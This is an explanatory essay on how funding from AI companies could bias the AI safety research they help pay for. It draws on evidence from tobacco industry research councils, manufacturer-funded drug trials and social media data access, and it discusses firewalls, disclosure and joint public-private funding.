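# Independence of AI safety research co-funded by the companies it scrutinizes

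## How company money can affect research

AI safety research examines how AI systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. AI companies do much of this research themselves, and they now help fund some of the work done by universities, non-profit groups and government institutes. A company may therefore help pay for a study that shows its own product to be unsafe. For decades, researchers in medicine and public health have asked whether a company's funding biases research on its products and which rules can prevent that bias.

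Co-funding means that at least one AI company and at least one government or philanthropy jointly pay for a research programme. In an early case, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) joined with Amazon in 2019 to support research on fairness in AI. Each committed up to $10 million over three years, according to *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*, a report by the engineering society ASME. University teams applied to NSF, whose 2021 call set project budgets at $600,000 to $1 million. Under the programme's terms, as quoted by the technology site Packt Hub, each funder paid its share of a joint award through its own funding instrument, so a team could have both NSF and Amazon as sponsors of the same project. Other programmes, such as the Alignment Project led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, pool money from several funders and award grants through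 a common process.

Co-funding gives governments a larger research programme for the same public spending. NSF also argued that industry partners help researchers to answer questions about fairness, and that putting new methods into working systems keeps the research relevant. Researchers may accept company support because experiments on large models can take more computing power than a university owns, and some require a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or internal records that only the developer can supply. Even *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*, a paper on teaching people about corporate influence, acknowledges that corporate money has helped many branches of science to advance. Refusing the money shrinks the programme, and some of the studies lost might have embarrassed the company.

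### Three kinds of independence

A team has independence over its findings if it would report the same results from the same work whoever paid for it. Researchers test for a lack of this independence by comparing many company-funded studies with others. If they find that the company-funded studies reach results or conclusions that suit the funder more often, they call this a funding effect. Such comparisons can show that a difference exists without showing how it arose, as Lisa Bero, a specialist in research integrity, told the workshop reported in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

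Company money can influence which questions researchers study. This is called agenda bias, and it can occur even if every published finding is correct. Funding can also make researchers less willing to criticize the company. A team might publish accurate numbers about a model but soften the press release, or decline to tell a legislature that the company acted recklessly. A contract that guarantees freedom to publish protects the team's ability to report those numbers, but it does nothing about studies that nobody proposed and has little effect on what the team says in public.

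A payment creates a conflict of interest, a situation in which a second interest, such as income from a company, could sway a judgement, whether or not it does. The payment alone does not prove that any of the failures described above occurred. Outsiders may distrust a team in that situation even if its work is impeccable. Their distrust can do real damage, but the public's trust or distrust of a study is not evidence of whether it is sound or biased.

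### From the call for proposals to the next grant

A company can influence research before anyone applies for funding, through the call for proposals, which sets out what a programme will pay for. Internal papers from 1959 to 1971 show that the sugar industry funded work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that break up plaque, which drew attention away from eating less sugar. According to Bero, research funded by the gambling industry tends to stress the psychology and genetics of addicts. All of this research may be good science. The University of Sydney (2018) described a review of 36 articles on corporate influence over research agendas; 19 of them showed industry favouring questions about things companies can sell. The evidence on universities is more mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites some analyses that found a skew towards private needs and others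 that found no significant one. It also points out that the work relies on case studies or on asking researchers, who may not notice what has shaped their agenda.

A public partner does not automatically prevent company money from influencing research. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 publications on eight industries and found that corporate tactics include shaping government bodies' research priorities through access, funding and political power. The review selected publications about such tactics, so it shows what companies have done but gives little evidence of how often. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reported that critics had a similar worry about Amazon, that leading AI companies were trying to steer the fairness debate in their favour. NSF's programme description promised that funded projects would "enable broadened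 acceptance of AI systems", though fairness research might equally show which systems people ought to reject. Still, an agency that wants a strong national AI industry could have written that sentence without Amazon's influence.

Funders most often build a firewall around the choice of grantees. A firewall is a rule or body that keeps the funder out of choosing projects, running studies and deciding on publication. According to the terms in Packt Hub, Amazon had no role in selecting proposals, and the agency gave it only summary figures, such as the number of submissions and how many fell into each rating category. Because a firewall applies to the company as an organization, an independent panel also needs recusal, which means that a person with a conflict of interest withdraws from a particular decision, such as scoring a grant application. Otherwise, a panel member who consults for the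 company could take part in decisions from which the firewall excludes it.

Once a project starts, researchers may also rely on the company for data, models or computing that they cannot get elsewhere and that the company can withdraw. This access dependence means they could lose those resources even if their grant is secure, and a firewall around grant selection does not prevent this.

Funders can also influence research more subtly, through study design. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from social media. Twitter researchers tested whether notes correcting false posts reduced sharing, but they counted only sharing after a note went up, when most of it had already happened. Researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, accepted a significance threshold of p < 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05, when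 they looked for benefits to users' well-being. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.) Later studies of possible political harms applied stricter corrections. This contrast suggests the company's interests may have played a role, but a study that tests many outcomes at once should correct for doing so, and the papers also differ in age and purpose.

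One remedy for flexible design is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and guarantees publication whatever the result. Both assume that nobody has seen the results yet. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that a company with its own data can run the analysis privately and only then decide whether to invite academics to take part.

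Funders' most familiar form of pressure is over publication. Bero told the National Academies workshop that contracts occasionally give sponsors the right to read a paper before publication, and that researchers have told her that funders later propose changes to the contract. An AI company can have a legitimate reason to read a paper early, since it may expose a trade secret or a security hole the company has not yet fixed. A right to comment within a fixed period meets that need without letting the company block publication, as a right to approve the paper would.

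A company can also leave studies alone and publicize only those with welcome results, so that readers see a skewed sample of honest work. The usual safeguard is disclosure, a public statement of who paid for a study and what other ties its authors have to interested companies, but it is often incomplete. The award list that accompanies NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* includes only the agency's portion of the budgets, so a reader learns that Amazon paid but not how much. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people on Meta's research site whom the company had funded or given fellowships, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. This gap may indicate undisclosed funding, but it doesn't measure how much, because one figure counts people and the other papers, and some recipients may have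 published nothing relevant.

Readers can learn from a funding disclosure that they should be careful, but not how careful. In the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the clinical researcher Adrian Hernandez said disclosure is only one part of a working policy, and that institutions must also assess the interests, manage them, and enforce the management plan. He wanted in-kind support disclosed along with cash. In AI, in-kind support would include free computing and special access to models.

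The last point of influence is the next grant. Researchers who hope for renewal have a reason to hold back criticism even if nobody at the company asks them to, and this is hard to study because withheld criticism leaves no record. A company's response to unwelcome research is sometimes visible. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) recounts how drug manufacturers cancelled their contracts with the heart researcher R. A. Winkle after he identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously.

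### The selection effect

Winkle's case was part of a larger episode in which, according to Holman and Bruner, corruption was not the main problem. Irregular heartbeats precede many heart attacks, so some cardiologists reasoned that drugs to suppress the irregularity would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Manufacturers funded researchers who used the quicker measure. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure became the default even for scientists without company money. A large randomized trial reported in 1989 then found that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands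 of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had held the same views before he took the money, and several company-funded researchers even helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. This is a selection effect, in which a funder biases a body of research by supporting researchers whose methods or topics already suit it, without changing anyone's work. Holman and Bruner say this requires that researchers differ in their methods, that the profession reward output, and that the company be able to choose whom it supports.

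They then built a simulation in which nobody could be corrupted, even unconsciously. Twenty simulated researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher's method has its own fixed error, so some see the drug as better than it is. In every round, each researcher runs trials of whichever option looks better, then updates on their own and their neighbours' results using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Occasionally a newcomer replaces one of the researchers and copies the method of an existing member, with a probability proportional to that member's number of trials. The company funds anyone whose method inflates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, and the funding pays only for extra trials.

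The simulated community settled on the better option less often once the company began paying, and less often still as it paid more. When all the researchers used the same method, company money had no effect. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, uses this result to argue that drug approval rules limit such influence because they narrow the range of methods. A company has more methods to choose from when no regulator prescribes how to test its product.

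Company money can lower the share of papers that report harm even if no researcher changes methods. In an invented example, fifty labs use method A, which finds harm in 60% of studies, and fifty use method B, which finds it in 20%. If each lab publishes one paper, 40 of the 100 papers report harm. If a company then pays for the B labs to triple their output, they publish 150 papers, of which 30 report harm. The A labs still publish 50, of which 30 report harm, so the overall share falls to 60 in 200, or 30%. If a public partner pays for the A labs to triple their output too, the share returns to 40%.

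Tripling A's output takes 100 extra papers. The same public money has quite different effects if the partner spends it by another rule:

| Who gets extra money | Papers from A labs | Papers from B labs | Share reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 | 40% |
| B labs, from the company | 50 | 150 | 30% |
| B labs from the company, A labs from the public partner | 150 | 150 | 40% |
| B labs from the company, all labs equally from the public partner | 100 | 200 | 33% |
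| B labs from the company, the most productive labs (all B) from the public partner | 50 | 250 | 27% |

Public co-funding offsets the bias from company money only if the public partner allocates its money by different criteria from the company's. Criteria that seem neutral can make the bias worse. In a simulation by Holman and Bruner, a public funder that rewarded the most productive researchers deepened the bias, while one that ignored company-paid trials when judging productivity reduced it considerably.

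The arithmetic doesn't determine which method is right. If B is better, the company has improved the literature by accident, and a public funder that backed A because A finds harm would be repeating the company's mistake of choosing a method for its results. A public funder can better justify supporting sound methods that companies have passed over. The simulation also assumes that the company knows exactly how biased each method is, whereas a real one has to guess from past papers. Real review panels also read proposals instead of only counting output.

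Company money can affect a co-funded programme in two ways. If one selection process awards both funders' money and the company has a say in it, the public half goes to the same labs and does not offset the company's influence. Company money from outside the programme can also help researchers build the records that merit review favours. Amazon described the fairness awards as the agency's independent decisions under its merit review process, but such a process can still favour those researchers. A firewall within the programme removes the company's say in selection but not this advantage.

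### When the company also holds the data

An outside scientist could buy cigarettes and test the smoke without asking the manufacturer, but researchers who study digital technology often have no such option. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that their field differs from others because the company under study also generates and controls the data, and may fund the researcher too. They compare this to a world in which only oil companies could see how fossil fuels affect the climate.

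Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how companies can affect research by controlling access to data. Most social media platforms once let academics collect data in bulk, then restricted or closed that access. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing scheme with Meta, waited almost two years for data. Several papers had appeared before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Meta intended this, but they point out that outsiders had nothing to check the data against. Researchers who rely on official access may also hesitate to publish anything from data gathered without permission, for fear of losing that access.

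Companies can also choose which researchers they work with and limit the data those researchers see. In an ongoing project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit group that promotes transparent research, Meta gives four labs data on teenagers' use of its platform, but the labs may not ask what content the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that content mattered. Material close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw in their feeds, against 3.3% for other teenagers. Without that information, even a flawless study could miss the most likely source of harm. Meta also had to approve the experimental designs of outside academics who worked with it on studies of the 2020 US election.

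The imbalance in money is also large, though the figures Bak-Coleman and colleagues give are hard to compare. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while the US government spent $267 million on misinformation grants over the four years of the Biden administration. Most of Meta's spending goes to building products, and nobody outside the company knows how much it spends studying their effects.

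Most of these cases come from social media. AI is somewhat easier to study in one respect, because anyone can pay to use a released model and test how it behaves. But companies keep unreleased models, training data and usage records to themselves, and researchers often need these to find out whether a developer noticed a danger or how often a failure occurs in real use.

Even so, Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an "absolute firewall" between companies and academics, because collaboration can give researchers access to otherwise unavailable data and help get findings used in products. They propose that independent boards without competing interests, rather than companies, decide who may analyse sensitive data in secure facilities. The law would require companies to provide the data, as the European Union's Digital Services Act has begun to do for online platforms.

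## Tobacco companies' research councils

The independent boards that Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose have a discouraging precedent. In 1954, US tobacco companies set up a research fund with a board of respected outside scientists. The companies later bypassed the board when awarding some of the money, and much of what the board did award went to questions that posed little threat to cigarettes.

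By 1953 scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, *Reader's Digest* had told the public, and demand for cigarettes was falling. The companies hired Hill & Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the country, according to *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007). *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that the firm's head, John W. Hill, convinced the chief executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. In 1954 the companies bought a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers. Its two main messages were that nobody had proved that smoking caused disease and that the industry would pay for independent research to find out, according to *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry* (Gottlieb,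 Sweda and Guardino, 2005).

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, was meant to keep that promise. Its associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, came from the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. Its Scientific Advisory Board reviewed grant applications, much as a public funder's panel would. By 1986 the Council could announce that it had given more than $130 million to independent research, resulting in nearly 2,600 papers. The companies used this record at a 1990 Mississippi trial over a smoker's claim, where jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received Council grants.

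### Money that went around the board

Most of what outsiders know about the Council comes from internal documents that whistleblowers and lawsuits exposed in the 1990s. Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, uses these documents to show that the board reviewed only part of what the Council funded. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the Council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects". Lawyers selected these projects, helped to design them, and helped to publicize the results. Because lawyers were in charge, the companies could also claim legal privilege, which made it easier to keep unfavorable results from opponents in court. In a 1978 memo, Ernest Pepples, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote that some special projects were meant to find scientists and doctors who might testify for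 the industry in lawsuits or before legislators.

The special projects came to roughly a tenth of the Council's announced spending, though the two figures cover different years, so the ordinary grants matter more for judging the Council as a whole. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares technology firms with tobacco companies, says these grants undoubtedly paid for a considerable amount of good research. But most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who controlled the funds, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that assumed smoking was dangerous or nicotine was addictive. They looked for projects that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds, and otherwise favoured basic cancer research, which was worth doing but unlikely to show soon whether smokers should stop. Even a board that judges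 every proposal on its merits can fail to address the main question if someone else decides which proposals it sees.

Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, when second-hand smoke had become the industry's main worry. Bero reports that the Center awarded $11.2 million from 1989 to 1993 through a board of scientific advisers, and that 70% of those projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It awarded another $4.0 million through a board of tobacco executives, and almost two-thirds of those projects concerned second-hand smoke. The executives thus kept control of much of the research that could hurt sales. Most of their projects measured how much smoke people were exposed to, and few looked at whether anyone fell ill. The exposure measurements helped the industry argue that the doses were too low to matter. A congressional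 subcommittee later found altered and fabricated data in one Center-funded study, which had concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking.

The US government sued the companies for racketeering in 1999. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Kessler (2006) found that they had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government alleged. She wrote that the industry's lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake", in a passage reprinted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*. She also found that the lawyers had used grants from both bodies to subsidize friendly witnesses. The companies denied this account. Gottlieb and colleagues report that a lawyer for Brown & Williamson told the court that the executives who met in December 1953 had not intended to defraud anyone, and that it had been reasonable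 in the 1960s to call the link to disease unproven. Kessler accepted that scientists had reached no consensus before 1964, so the companies' public doubts were easier to defend in the Council's first decade than later. But she also found that the companies had recognized the growing evidence internally during those years. An appeals court unanimously upheld the finding of liability in 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

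By then, a 1998 settlement between the companies and US states had dissolved both the Council and the Center, and Kessler's ruling barred the companies from re-creating either one, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* explains. Philip Morris had already started a programme in 2000 with a structure similar to the Center's. Three of the programme's six advisory board members had earlier ties to the Center.

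### Reviews of passive smoking

The documents show what the companies intended, but not how much their efforts affected the published literature. Deborah Barnes and Bero tried to measure that effect in a 1998 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. They chose review articles because doctors and policymakers often rely on them instead of the original research, and because reviews of passive smoking disagreed sharply. According to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, they searched the medical databases Medline and Embase and a database of symposium proceedings, and found 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded them.

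Barnes and Bero hypothesized in advance that reviews finding passive smoking harmless would be of poorer quality, appear in symposium proceedings without peer review, and have authors with ties to the tobacco industry. They scored each review's quality and recorded its conclusion, whether it was peer reviewed, which diseases it covered and when it was published. They then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with whether a review concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, holding the other factors constant.

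| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry tie | 88.4 | 16.4 to 476.5 |
| Quality score | 1.5 | below 0.1 to 67.5 |
| No peer review | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.4 |
| Lung cancer, against other outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2 to 10.3 |
| Heart disease, against other outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2 to 14.7 |
| Year of publication | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and only the interval for industry ties excludes 1. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the BMJ was wrong to report an odds ratio of 88.4 as making a conclusion 88 times as likely. If, for example, 9% of reviews by unaffiliated authors found no harm, an odds ratio of 88.4 would mean that about 90% of reviews by affiliated authors did, which is ten times the share. The confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the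 data, is wide because 106 articles is a small sample for this kind of analysis. In the example above, it would put the affiliated authors' share anywhere from about 62% to 98%, which is far above 9% even at the low end.

The other rows deserve some caution. Bero says quality was not associated with the conclusions, but the interval, from below 0.1 to 67.5, is too wide to show much either way. She also describes the key factor as the author's affiliation in one place and industry sponsorship in another. These can differ, since a scientist who consults for a tobacco company might write a review the company did not pay for.

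### What so large an odds ratio proves

Chance is not a plausible explanation for an odds ratio of 88, and neither is any of the article features that Barnes and Bero controlled for, although they could measure quality only loosely. They did not control for what the authors believed before they had any tie to the industry. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how the industry's lawyers looked for academics whose research already suited the industry. That selection alone could produce an association this strong.

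The evidence on passive smoking also left more room for honest doubt than the evidence on smoking did. A large European study published in 1998 found that the non-smoking spouses of smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer. An increase that small is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between households, so a careful scientist in the 1980s could reasonably have doubted the link, and the companies could choose from scientists who sincerely did. Whether the companies bought opinions or promoted ones that scientists already held matters for the choice of safeguard, because a contract that protects a scientist's freedom to publish does not stop a company from choosing a scientist who already agrees with it.

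Other evidence shows that the industry sometimes changed what studies reported. In 1981 the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking passive smoking to lung cancer. The industry paid for another study in Japan to show that his result was an error caused by smokers being misclassified as non-smokers. Bero recounts that Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for tobacco companies, managed the project, and that an industry consultant published the results as sole author. One of the Japanese investigators, E. Yano, had kept the original data. He reported that the published analysis left out data that did not support the industry's argument, and that the full data changed the conclusion. The paper disclosed financial support from "several companies of the tobacco industry" but not the law firm's role.

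*Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* examines another case, an industry-funded review whose conclusions about second-hand smoke changed. It rejects the defence that academics keep final approval of what they publish, arguing that the industry pays for such work to get favourable messages into print. These cases prove that direct interference happened, but not how much of the 88.4 figure it accounts for.

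### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Council did more damage by influencing which questions scientists studied and what the public believed than fabricated or trimmed data did. At the National Academies workshop, David Michaels, a public health professor, described an internal industry memo with the line "doubt is our product" and a newsletter that the industry sent to physicians and researchers, with stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". Sound research helped this campaign because a fund with distinguished advisers and thousands of respectable papers lent credibility to the claim that scientists were still looking into the matter. Company money could similarly bias which questions AI researchers study.

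Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and linking a death to cigarettes is easier than linking damage to democracy to an algorithm. No lawsuit has opened the technology companies' files as the tobacco suits did, so Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies set out to distort research. They also say they chose tobacco partly because dislike of the industry would make readers think harder about conflicts of interest. The comparison may persuade readers, but it may also lead them to assume an intent that nobody has shown.

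Several AI companies also publicly state that their product may be dangerous, whereas the tobacco companies' strategy depended on denying this. If a company has already warned that AI could do serious harm, its rivals, courts and legislators can quote the warning back to it, so it gains little from a study that finds no danger. Bad news can also be commercially useful to an AI developer, which can often fix a fault that outsiders find in a model, whereas tobacco companies had no safe cigarette to sell. On this view, the remedies that suit tobacco may be too harsh for AI. Several journals, including the *BMJ* since 2013, refuse research funded by the tobacco industry, according to Tobacco in Australia. A similar ban on research funded by AI companies would exclude much of the work on making models safer.

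The counterargument is that a general warning about AI's dangers does a company little harm. The company can still want to hear that the model it is about to release is safe enough, or that voluntary measures make regulation unnecessary. Tobacco companies did something similar whenever denial was not an option. They ran programmes against youth smoking, typically in partnership with governments, and *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that internal documents showed the real purpose was to fight regulation. The programmes had no effect on youth smoking or increased it. The US National Cancer Institute also invited tobacco representatives to help plan research on a less hazardous cigarette, because they knew the product and would have to make any safer version. These were good reasons, but acting on them gave the industry a seat on the committee that set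 the agenda. Governments have much the same reasons to work with AI companies today.

The warnings weaken the analogy where it concerns denial, but they have little bearing on agenda bias. If company money biases AI safety research, it will most likely produce narrower reassurances than the tobacco industry wanted, for example that a particular safeguard works or that a known risk is under control. A repeat of Barnes and Bero's study could miss this entirely if it sorted AI papers by whether they call the technology dangerous. It would need to record whether each paper judged a specific model or safeguard adequate, and whether the company that made it had funded the paper.

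## Drug trials paid for by manufacturers

Researchers can measure the effect of funding better in medicine than in any other field, because each drug trial tests a particular product and its authors often state who paid. Measuring the effect in AI papers would require the same kind of comparison between studies with different funders.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, is a review from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Where enough papers reported the same measure, Lundh and colleagues pooled their results into a risk ratio, which is the share of company-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it.

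| Feature | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

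If 60% of other studies found that a product worked, a risk ratio of 1.27 would put the figure for company-sponsored studies at about 76%. That gap is much smaller than the one Barnes and Bero found in reviews of passive smoking. In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Bero, who also worked on the Cochrane review, called the review "definitive evidence" of bias. The review's own grades are more modest, with moderate quality for the evidence on efficacy results and low quality for that on conclusions. The result on harms is the closest to AI safety research, which looks for harm, but it is also the weakest. It rests on four papers, and its confidence interval is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

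Lundh and colleagues also checked whether company-sponsored studies were worse run. Standard checks cover, for example, whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random, followed them to the end, and was blinded, meaning that patients and doctors did not know who was getting which treatment. The two groups did not differ on most of these points, and the company-sponsored studies did better on blinding. A reviewer would therefore not find the cause of the gap by checking how carefully each trial was run. Either the bias enters somewhere else, or there is no bias and companies test better products.

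### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

The simplest way for a manufacturer to get a favorable result is to compare its drug with a weak alternative. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company, or with a different dose of the same drug. Even a faultless trial of this kind doesn't show whether the drug works better than a competitor's. If a company does test against a competitor's drug, it can choose a dose of that drug that is too low to work well or high enough to cause side effects.

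*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found that 85% of company-funded trials had a positive main result, against 67% of those with no declared industry funding. The gap was smaller within each type of comparison, at 14 percentage points among trials that compared the therapy with an active drug and 9 among those that compared it with a placebo or nothing. Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, but only 37 trials had no declared industry funding, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

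A sponsor can also choose what to measure. In *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) examined 509 trials from three leading medical journals. For each trial they calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of a good outcome on the new treatment divided by the odds on the comparison treatment. In drug trials that measured something patients would notice, such as a stroke or death, the odds ratio was only slightly higher with company funding (1.55) than with non-profit funding (1.29). In drug trials that used a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test or a scan, the odds ratios were 4.10 with company funding and 1.66 with non-profit funding. The surrogate figures come from only 31 company-funded and 11 non-profit trials, but they fit the history of the heart-rhythm drugs, which many researchers judged by their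 effect on the heartbeat instead of on deaths.

### The antidepressant trials that journals never printed

Outsiders usually can't tell when a company publishes only some of its trials, because they don't know what is missing. They can for antidepressants, since a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) searched the medical journals for each of 74 trials the FDA had reviewed, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients.

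The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, made them look positive, and three were published with results that readers could recognize as disappointing. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full set did, and for individual drugs the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

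Turner and colleagues could not determine whether the companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also had no publicly funded trials for comparison, and publicly funded researchers leave work unpublished too. Studies conflict on whether company-funded trials have a worse publication record. Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl (2010), in *Outcome reporting among drug trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that 32% of company-funded trials were published within two years of completion, compared with 56% of trials with only non-profit funding. *Phase IV Drug Trials With a Canadian Site*, which looked at 864 trials of drugs already on the market, found that company-funded trials published their results more often and sooner. Which trials go unpublished matters more here than how quickly others appear, and nearly all the missing antidepressant trials had unwelcome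 results.

### Do companies just back likelier winners?

Companies have good reason to avoid trials they expect to fail. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, one study put the median cost of a company-funded late-stage trial at $21.4 million. A company will probably drop its weaker drugs before spending this much, while a public funder may take on questions whose answers are very uncertain. In that case, company-funded trials should succeed more often than publicly funded ones, even if every trial is honest and every result is published. The Cochrane review can't show whether this explains the difference, because most of the studies it compares tested different products.

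One way to deal with this objection is to compare trials with similar results, as *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues, 2003) did for 370 trials. After adjustment for the drug's effectiveness, its side effects and the quality of the trial, the odds that the new drug was recommended as the treatment of choice were 5.3 times as high in company-funded trials as in trials with only non-profit funding (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 14.4). Better drugs can't easily explain this, since the adjustment accounts for how well the drugs performed. Conclusions seem to have been more favorable in company-funded trials even when the results were similar.

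The other way is to compare trials of the same drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, many of which tested the same pair of drugs with different funders. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved than when it was compared with the same alternative without the manufacturer's involvement. It was also much more likely to be the most effective drug in its trial.

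Oostrom found that the objection is partly right. Companies do test more effective drugs, and they test them against weaker treatments, which skews a simple comparison of company-funded trials with others. But the 49% figure comes from comparing trials of the same drugs, and it falls only somewhat when the analysis accounts for how long a drug has been on the market. The trials had similar doses, lengths and types of patient, and adding unpublished trials removed most of the difference. This suggests that companies mainly influenced which trials were published, as in Turner's data, and did less to rig the trials.

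This result covers only psychiatric drugs, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to show a clear effect on their own. Oostrom also counted a drug as sponsored if an author had merely declared ties to its manufacturer, although excluding those cases made little difference. Only 54 of the trials had no manufacturer behind any of the drugs. For drug pairs that independent researchers had also tested, the effect was 39%. Among company-funded trials alone it was 83%, probably because each company was trying to beat the other.

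### Trials with both company and public money

The most useful evidence on co-funding comes from trials that a company and a public or non-profit body paid for together. In 2006, Paul Ridker and Jose Torres reported in *JAMA* on heart trials from three major journals. Results favored the newer treatment in 49% of the 104 trials with only non-profit funding, 56.5% of the 62 with joint funding, and 67.2% of the 137 with only company funding.

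Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the company-funded and non-profit trials, but the position of the jointly funded trials is much less certain. There were only 62 of them, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 44% to 69%, and includes the figures for both other groups. The results are therefore compatible with joint funding removing all of the funding effect or none of it.

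Several other studies have analyzed trials with mixed funding separately. Als-Nielsen and colleagues also found jointly funded trials in the middle. Bourgeois and colleagues compared trials funded mainly by a non-profit or other non-federal body, with and without additional company money. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues, 2015) had by far the largest sample, with 13,238 completed trials, including 1,569 with mixed funding. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado had 117 jointly funded trials.

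| Study | Measure | Non-profit or public | Joint | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Als-Nielsen and colleagues | Trials recommending the new drug | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Ridker and Torres | Trials favouring the newer treatment | 49% | 56.5% | 67.2% |
| Bourgeois and colleagues | Published trials with positive results | 61.2% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| Ramagopalan and colleagues | Odds of a significant result, relative to public funding | 1 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
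| Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado | Odds ratio for a good outcome on the new treatment | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.92 |

In four of the five studies, jointly funded trials favoured the new treatment less than company-funded ones did. In the fifth, by Bourgeois and colleagues, the two kinds of trial favoured it almost equally. That result is hard to dismiss as chance, because non-profit trials with company money differed from those without it (p = 0.013). Company money may have influenced those trials, or companies may have contributed to the trials that looked most promising, but the data don't show which.

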